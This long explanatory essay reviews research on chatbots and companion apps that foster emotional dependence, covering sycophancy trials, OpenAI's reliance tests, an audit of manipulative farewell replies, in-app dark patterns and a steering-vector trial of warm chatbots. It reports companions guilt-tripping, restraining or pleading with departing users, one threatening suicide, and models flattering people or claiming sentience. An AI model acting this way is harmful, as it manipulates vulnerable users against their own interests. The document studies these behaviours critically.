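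So flattery can change people's inclinations, and because the trial was randomised, this is hard to attribute to lonely people choosing flattering chatbots. It is still an inference that flattery leaves people worse off when they stop using the chatbot. Lower satisfaction with human company would count as separation damage only if it lasted after people stopped, and the trial ended with the last conversations. The trial also didn't show dependence steadily deepening, since the shift toward the chatbot appeared early and then held. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood kept rising, although the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions.

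People can also come to rely on a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with flattery. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and had eight of them keep diaries for four weeks. The paper describes constant validation as one reason people kept coming back, sometimes despite their own worries about it. But participants had often started using chatbots this way because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to burden their friends. For most of them, the chatbot filled a gap in support rather than replacing anyone.

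### Are ratings the best evidence of what people want?

A defender of thumbs ratings could say that all this is condescending, because users know things about their own lives that OpenAI's testers don't, and a company needs a strong reason to overrule them for their own good. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People also choose flattery when they can see the alternatives. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

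The reasons people gave for picking the sycophantic chatbot make this less decisive. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ease is a good reason to choose a chatbot for company, but a weak one if you want to know whether to leave your job. Many people also seem not to realise when a chatbot is flattering them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair," and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical one. A thumbs-up for what a user believes is an independent opinion therefore doesn't show that the user wanted agreement.

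Ratings are therefore good evidence of how users felt about a reply. They become weaker evidence of what people want as a reply's value depends more on things the user can't yet see, such as a failed booking or the advice's effect on a marriage. This is a reason to use other evidence alongside ratings. Overruling users altogether would discard many useful complaints.

OpenAI proposed asking people for feedback later, which would reveal harms that become visible with time. Researchers have since measured short-term and long-term preferences separately in a four-week trial. Later feedback would still miss some harms, because a person who has stopped confiding in friends may be very satisfied with the chatbot they now confide in, and may never connect the chatbot with their withdrawal from friends.

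### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its published safety testing. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which adds to the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, introduced a test for replies that break OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT." A newer version of the test uses simulated users who press the model over a long conversation, and another model checks its replies.

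OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the policy in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two comparable and says it saw no increase in bad replies on emotional reliance when it tried the new model on real users. On a separate test for users under 18, the score fell from 93.7% to 92.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

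The first score is measured per message, so a small change in it can mean a large change in the share of conversations with a failure. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one about 20% of the time at the old rate (1 − 0.989²⁰) and about 55% of the time at the new one. Failures probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the true shares would be lower.

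OpenAI's stated policy has become fairly strict. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that with users of any age the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships." With teenagers, it must also refuse romantic role-play and not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

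These tests examine what the model writes, but a person can become reliant on it through many messages that all pass. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week trial was told to agree with people and support their views, which it could do without breaking a rule against encouraging exclusive relationships. A separate test for sycophancy would be the natural way to catch such replies. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was building such tests into its launch process, but the August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't use it to judge whether the new model flatters people more or less than the old one.

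## Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Saying goodbye to a companion app and reading its reply is a simpler test than OpenAI's. The user has just said they want to leave, so a reply that works against that is fairly easy to recognise.

Some people say goodbye to companion apps instead of just closing them. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and his colleagues examined three sets of real conversations and found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. The share was much higher after long conversations and exceeded half on some apps, according to the Harvard Gazette. The app's response to a goodbye therefore matters most for people who have just had a long conversation with it.

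### Six apps and 1,200 farewells

The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Every conversation began on a new account or in a fresh chat, and the farewell came after only four exchanges. Two coders then read the replies and marked the emotionally manipulative ones.

PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, produced no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%.

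Someone who has one conversation a day and says goodbye in a fifth of them would get about two manipulative replies a month at the 37.4% rate. This assumes the apps treat long-standing users like new ones, which the audit couldn't check.

The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, "premature exit," covers replies such as "You're leaving already?" People say this to departing dinner guests without manipulating anyone, and excluding such replies would lower the average for the five apps to about 25%. Replies in which the character grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going are harder to excuse.

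### What the replies do to people who are leaving

To test whether these replies work, the researchers built a companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once by pressing a button and confirming, or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand.

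One line played on the fear of missing out. Jessie accepted the goodbye but added that it wanted to say one more thing. People who got the friendly goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average, while people who got this line sent 3.60, almost sixteen times as many. (The paper's "up to 14x" appears to count only the increase.)

The last column of the table comes from a later experiment with different people, who rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to quit an app that replied this way.

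| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral goodbye | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physically holds the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
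| Claims that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used two tactics.

All five lines kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The plea "I exist solely for you" was the least effective, adding 26 seconds and less than one message.

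Some of this extra conversation was people trying to leave again. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many were polite. When Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, the person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST."

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and whether they had expected to enjoy talking further. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of the missing-out line. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five lines but not for the extra time, which fits a short, annoyed reply. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation had ended, so the ratings may partly reflect how the rest of it went.

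A follow-up with 1,160 people supports the finding about enjoyment. The missing-out line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. This casts doubt on the assumption behind Chai's reward model that people keep talking because they enjoy it.

The follow-up also compared people who had talked to the companion for five minutes with people who had talked for fifteen, and found no difference in how well the line worked. The tactic therefore doesn't need a relationship to work, but this also means the experiments reveal little about relationships. Participants had nothing to lose by leaving Jessie, and staying another minute and a half with a chatbot they had just met isn't dependency. The experiments do show that a reply can delay someone's exit without making the conversation more enjoyable.

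### Which tactics would a company keep?

In the later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app called Companiona. The line describing physical restraint and the line claiming emotional harm made them much more inclined to quit and to warn others. Both lines also raised their agreement that the company deserved to be sued, from 17 out of 100 to 37 for restraint and 31 for claimed harm. The missing-out line had no significant effect on any of these responses.

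The farewell line that kept people longest was also among the safest for the company. A company that judged farewells only by the next ten minutes of use would choose that line, as would one that also tracked complaints and cancellations.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" such manipulation. His own results differ slightly. Participants rated the missing-out line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but this didn't make them want to quit. They were also reading someone else's conversation, which probably made the trick easier to spot. An April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive manipulative intent. Awareness gives users some protection, but these are the tactics that annoy them least.

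### Leaving after months together

Chen and Hiniker studied people who had a relationship to lose, interviewing 16 young adults from seven countries for about an hour each about their romances with AI companions. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some of the relationships had lasted more than a year, and six had ended.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything," she said. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her. Another participant tried to give up the app Kindroid but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive.

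Companions also asked for care when users weren't trying to leave. One woman's companion demanded to know every morning whether she really loved it or only needed something from it, and repeatedly rejected her assurances that she loved it. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when she got notifications asking why she was with someone else.

The young woman whose character threatened suicide had chosen him without knowing the book he came from, and at first she thought he was a gentleman. She left despite the threat, but it made leaving painful and frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

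Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns," which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to serve the product's interests. The term is broader than engineered dependency, since it would also cover a companion that talks someone into buying a virtual necklace, even if that person could leave without regret.

Sixteen participants are too few to show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their companions. The participants also chose which excerpts to share.

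Full chat logs avoid that last problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic.

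### Staying to look after the companion

De Freitas thinks companions appeal directly to a person's caregiving system. Few other objects of attachment can make such a direct appeal. A celebrity doesn't ask a particular fan for comfort, and a pet needs care but can't put a reproach into words. A companion can ask its user for comfort or reproach them at any hour, and can praise them in the next sentence.

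De Freitas suggests that people may withdraw from friends partly because they are giving the companion the care they would otherwise give to other people. Researchers have mostly overlooked this possibility, and the usual explanation is that the companion satisfies people's need for company. He expects older people who have lost a partner or a pet to be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after.

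The experiment with Jessie gives this idea little support. The line that appealed most directly to care was the least effective, and guilt did not explain its effect. The researchers had expected this, since people seldom feel responsible for someone they met 15 minutes earlier. Participants still showed some signs of care. Of those who wrote back after that line, 54% did so politely, and one participant kept reassuring Jessie while repeating that they had to go.

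The woman who had to declare her love every morning is a better example. She told Chen and Hiniker that a companion may be "the one who needs companionship more," because it can feel alive only when its user talks to it. She also suspected that its unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but she still felt that way.

De Freitas proposes two tests. In the first, researchers would strengthen some users' attachment, for instance through repeated conversations in which both user and companion confide, and then see whether a distressed farewell keeps those users in the conversation longer. If it keeps them no longer than it keeps strangers, that would count against the hypothesis. The second would check whether feeling responsible for a companion explains why people who use one withdraw from others, even after accounting for how attached they are. This test is harder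 to interpret, because people who have already lost touch with friends may come to feel responsible for the companion as a result.

### Levels, coins and daily rewards

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the screens, menus and prices that surround the conversation in companion apps. They recorded scripted sessions with Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025, before and after buying a subscription, and counted 276 instances of dark patterns. They define a dark pattern as an interface that distorts users' choices or information for the designer's benefit and at the users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it.

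Replika, Linky and Paradot turn the relationship into a game with levels. Users move up by taking certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. The apps also give users virtual currency for opening them each day. Users who leave lose their level and any unspent coins. Airline miles create the same kind of lock-in, but in these apps the levels represent closeness to a character.

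The apps also use the character to sell. Replika places the companion's figure behind its subscription screens and has it respond warmly when the user buys it something. Paradot tells users it is creating memories, then shows an upgrade offer when they try to look at them. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so even a short visit earns money.

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, while Paradot's sent a portrait of itself with a blank expression. These replies came from one message per app, so they don't show how often each companion responds this way.

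The total of 276 counts how many such features the researchers found and doesn't measure how strongly any of them affects users. The researchers also sometimes disagreed about where to draw the line between marketing and manipulation. Their sessions were too short to show how much a level matters to someone who has spent a year earning it.

### Who wrote the pleas?

The levels and daily rewards are much better evidence of intent than the farewells are. Someone at the company had to decide that a relationship should have levels, but a plea to stay could have come from fiction in the model's training data. De Freitas and his colleagues do not determine the cause of the pleas.

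Some of the replies look like fiction. The arm-grabbing line puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates for those apps partly reflect which characters users like. Linky has a category called "Yandere," a term from Japanese comics and animation for a lover whose devotion turns obsessive or violent. A user who knowingly picks such a character has more or less asked for it to resist a goodbye.

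The mix of tactics also suggests that nobody had carefully optimised these farewells. The line about missing out worked best and caused no measurable backlash, but it appeared in only about 6% of the five apps' replies. The claim that leaving would hurt the companion was more common, even though it worked worst and put people off. However, the experiment tried only one wording of each tactic, so other wordings might change the ranking.

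Replika used manipulation in 31% of farewells, which is harder to explain through users' choices. The app gives each user a single companion rather than a catalogue of characters made by other people, and the researchers created a new companion for every conversation. The manipulation most likely came from the company's own model, training and instructions, even if no one there wanted it.

The researchers take Flourish as support for their view that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. Flourish gave no manipulative replies out of 200, which makes a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely and shows that an app can talk with people about their feelings and then let them leave. But Flourish has a different purpose from the other apps, and may well differ in its model, instructions and type of character too, so the result can't show which difference mattered. Chai complicates the argument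 further, because it has been unusually open about training for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used manipulation. A cleaner test would keep the model and character the same and change only the developer's instructions.

The origin of the pleas matters less for judging foreseeability. The audit became public in 2025 and named the apps, so any of these companies that has kept the behaviour since then can hardly claim it had no way of knowing.

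### The same behaviour in general-purpose models

Six of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had formed their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. ChatGPT was the companion that responded to a young man's tiredness by raising the possibility that he would stop talking to it.

Several benchmarks (standard sets of test messages) test for this behaviour in models not sold as companions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2024 and earlier for several dark patterns, including "user retention". Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate of user retention, at 97% of test conversations. These models are now obsolete, so the result mainly shows that the behaviour was common before companies paid it much attention.

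In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used Reddit posts about AI companionship to create 368 emotionally charged messages, then checked whether models' replies encouraged a bond with the AI or set limits on it. Encouragement was much more common in all four models they tested. When a user wrote that the model was the only one who truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was "here anytime," while Claude gently suggested nurturing human relationships as well.

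One of INTIMA's labels covers retention, which includes follow-up questions that prolong a conversation beyond what the user needed. Such questions are hard to distinguish from those a good listener would ask. The AI judges do seem to apply the labels consistently. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three judges to rate each behaviour as low, medium or high, and they gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with 22% expected from random ratings. But their ratings could still differ from those of the people receiving the replies. INTIMA also has no message category for goodbyes.

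The most recent results come from *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models, including several from September 2026, on 969 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT or that AI models had adapted from such messages. Its rules forbid "engagement hooks," tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. They also forbid flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the model as a replacement for human company.

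xAI's Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 28.6%, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in around 60%. These figures overstate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had led older models to break them. The figures also combine nine kinds of violation. Across all the models, the three most common kinds included replacing human relationships, at 63%, but not engagement hooks.

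Nineteen months before Grok 4.7, Grok 3 had the highest rate of all, 67.3%. Such a large drop within one company is better evidence than the Flourish comparison that developers can reduce this behaviour, although Huang and colleagues don't identify what xAI changed. More capable models didn't necessarily do better, and extra time to reason didn't help.

The scores describe how models behave by default. Huang and colleagues let an informed adult override the rules by asking for role-play, and they focused on everyday chat in selecting messages. But most of the pleas in this section come from romantic role-play. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion on Grok. When he said that talking to her had made him feel better, she called him "baby," asked him to tell her more and said she had all the time in the world for him.

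## A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied attachment over four weeks, much longer than the 15 minutes people had known Jessie before saying goodbye. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to a version of the same chatbot, and the versions differed in how relationship-seeking they were. The more relationship-seeking ones joked, claimed feelings and experiences, gradually confided in the user and seemed invested in them, while the less relationship-seeking ones were formal and impersonal.

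Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. A random half discussed personal matters such as health or relationships, while the others debated UK policy. Separately, the researchers gave a random half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants stayed to the end. In another study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

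Few participants would have called themselves companion users, but 33% of the main group had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### How the researchers controlled the dose

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight Meta model far behind today's best. The researchers needed open weights because their method changes the model's internal workings.

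A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the model's parameters.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A training algorithm adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. They tried this at several depths in the model and chose layer 31, where the vector strongly affected warmth with little loss of coherence.

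They could then set the strength with a multiplier, *λ*. The new activations are the old ones plus *λ* times the vector. If one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, a multiplier of 0.5 changes the activation to 2.2 and a multiplier of −1 changes it to 1.6. When *λ* is zero, the activations don't change, so the model is ordinary Llama.

Telling a chatbot to be "fairly warm" would have been easier than steering it, but less precise, and users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, chatbots given only instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

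The multiplier also lets researchers draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the chatbot's behaviour was, and their ratings rose linearly with *λ*. The main trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people on each.

People found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future at a multiplier of about 0.5. All three were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off by a chatbot that gushes or claims to live too much like a human.

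Other models are already close to the level of relationship-seeking that produces the most attachment. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with a multiplier of 0.28, and scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A company that made its chatbot slightly warmer whenever users liked the result could reach the level that produces the most attachment without measuring attachment.

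The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of multipliers, but its warm chatbots probably still flattered people more, which may explain some of their effect.

### Liking faded while attachment grew

The main comparisons are between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, and they leave out ordinary Llama. They therefore measure the difference between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one, which is probably larger than the difference between a warm chatbot and a typical one. All ratings in the table run from 0 to 100.

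| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

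The first row is an average over the month, during which the gap narrowed. People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a chatbot they had found dull. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would see something close to the 11-point lead.

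Separation distress, by contrast, increased. The researchers measured it every Friday by asking participants how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and the researchers' model implies a rise of about 2.5 points a week at the warmest dose and 1.3 at the coldest.

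Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good and attachment would be expected to show. But they were also about to lose a paid daily activity, which some may have enjoyed for its own sake. The pay was the same for everyone, so it could explain some of the overall rise but not the gap between warm and cold chatbots.

In a good friendship, the excitement also fades while the bond deepens, so declining appeal and growing attachment aren't worrying by themselves. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned that people felt less understood, by 1.70 points a week, and that the decline was faster with warmer chatbots. This result is hard to reconcile with the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people felt increasingly understood. Ibrahim's participants all talked about personal matters and gave ratings after each conversation, whereas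 half of Kirk's debated policy and all of them gave ratings once a week. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but neither trial tested whether they do.

Demand for future companionship increased only after repeated contact with a warm chatbot. A single session made no significant difference a month later. The topic mattered at least as much as the chatbot's personality, since people who discussed personal matters were 7.50 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who discussed policy. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not check who went on to download a companion app.

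Warm chatbots also raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.93 points, though most participants still thought it wasn't. Even a small shift could matter for the kind of plea De Freitas studies, because a companion's claim that leaving will hurt it is more persuasive to someone who thinks it might be true.

Participants noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory made almost no difference to how attached they became. Those whose chatbot had no memory still thought the warm versions were more personalised than the cold ones. This doesn't rule out lock-in through memory, since leaving after a month of short chats means losing much less than leaving after two years of them.

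### One person in 23

Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, because averages can't show whether the same people were liking the chatbot less and wanting it more. "Liking" combined the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and "wanting" was the weekly rating of sadness. Each trend could go up or down, giving four profiles.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
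|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% in the lower left as showing signals of dependency formation. That figure includes people who had a cold chatbot, so it does not measure how many people became dependent because of a warm design. To estimate the design's effect, the researchers calculated the number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one extra person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups.

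For every 23 people with a warm chatbot, one more had this profile than would have with a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. (This 23 is unrelated to the 23% above.) The reported odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Discussing personal matters instead of policy had the same effect. For every 11 people who had both a warm chatbot and personal conversations, one more had the profile than would have with neither. That is a difference of 9.1 points, or roughly 27% compared with 18%. This comparison is the closest to using a companion app.

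"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the classification depends on the direction of each trend and doesn't require anyone to feel unable to stop. Someone whose liking fell from 90 to 88 while their sadness rose from 5 to 8 would count. The warm chatbots also started out more appealing, so liking for them had further to fall, and a fall in liking is half of the definition. The statistical evidence is stronger for the combined comparison than for warmth alone, where the result would be borderline if the researchers had tested for a difference in either direction.

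### Goodbyes and wellbeing

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying took extra time for no extra pay, so the choice was a useful check on the questionnaires.

In the month-long study, 44% of participants said goodbye. Their average sadness was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest at the moderately warm dose and also fairly high at the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterward, about five times the share at any other dose.

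The odds that people said goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after the single session. Both groups came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so we can't be sure the extra weeks caused the increase.

Kirk and colleagues also gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Warmth made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect was 0 ± 0.05 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 ± 0.06 on social health, which rules out anything but a small average benefit or harm over four weeks. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this boost shrank over the month.

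People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same while those who discussed policy had improved, so the gap need not mean that confiding in a chatbot was harmful. Kirk and colleagues interpret it as an opportunity cost, though the comparison has the same weakness as the one for goodbyes.

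The trial found no lasting harm, but it wasn't designed to detect the kind that matters most for engineered dependency. The researchers measured sadness on the last day, which is part of what makes leaving hard, but they did not follow people through the weeks without the chatbot.

### People who use chatbots the most

Kirk's trial limited how long participants could talk with their chatbot. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded heavy use and meant the trial couldn't show whether warmth makes people talk for longer.

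*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people chose how much to use a chatbot. The researchers varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who used the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

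An earlier version of the analysis in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* credited the engaging voice with better results at ordinary levels of use. The later abstract drops that claim, which is a reason not to rely on it. Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the start, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have become less lonely anyway.

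Two differences between the trials may explain why Kirk and colleagues found effects of design and Fang and colleagues didn't. Kirk's trial compared chatbots that claim to have feelings with ones that avoid any relationship, which is a bigger difference than the cheerful voice tested in Fang's. Fang's trial was also less able to detect an effect because it had only about 330 people for each way of communicating, while Kirk's main comparison involved about 1,600.

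The finding about heavy users is harder to interpret because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted the chatbot more, reported more emotional dependence at the end, which suggests that the difference is partly due to who the heavy users are.

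In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and continued engagement was associated with lower wellbeing. This association seemed to be explained mainly by more engaged users spending less time with other people in person. The links were weak, however, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The researchers also measured in-person time in the same survey as later chatbot use, so they can't rule out that having less company led people to use the chatbot, rather than the reverse.

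People who mainly used chatbots for companionship at the start were no more likely than others to be using them a year later, which fits poorly with a simple account of companions trapping people. Intensity of use did predict who would continue. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI altogether.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on another year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using them for company may then make the loneliness worse.

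### Do companions relieve loneliness?

De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Loneliness fell after single conversations and over a week, seemingly because people felt heard. He also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students who didn't.

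A newer trial had a less favourable result. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, each student did one of three things: text with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text with another first-year student, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who had texted another person were less lonely at the end. Texting with Sam was no better for loneliness than writing the journal entries.

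The amount of conversation doesn't explain this. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were writing to Sam or to a person, according to 404 Media. De Freitas offers two other possible explanations: the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it isn't clear whether Sam remembered one day's conversation on the next. Students whose partners might attend the same lectures also had a better chance of forming a real friendship.

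The timing of the measurements probably explains some of the disagreement. The University of British Columbia's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. Someone who measured only that would conclude that Sam helped. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern, with better mood after each conversation but no change over the month. The choice of participants also matters. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of people around them and that a companion might do more for an isolated older person.

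Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot never gives them the chance. Students were more likely to return a kindness from a person than from Sam, even though Sam expressed more empathy. A developer could give users that chance by building a companion that appears to have troubles and need comforting, but De Freitas expects this design to make leaving hardest. Sam didn't ask for comfort, and after the trial the students who had used it were less likely to keep up the routine than those who had texted a person.

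### How many people are affected?

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of "heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

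This is far below Kirk's 23%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for warning signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Kirk and colleagues counted anyone whose ratings moved in a particular direction, including people who were barely attached.

OpenAI warns that its estimate could change a lot as its methods improve, because detecting something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is attached in this way, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 0.19% of users, and slightly more than half of those flags would be false alarms. The detector may also miss people, such as a man who has stopped seeing his friends but only asks ChatGPT about football.

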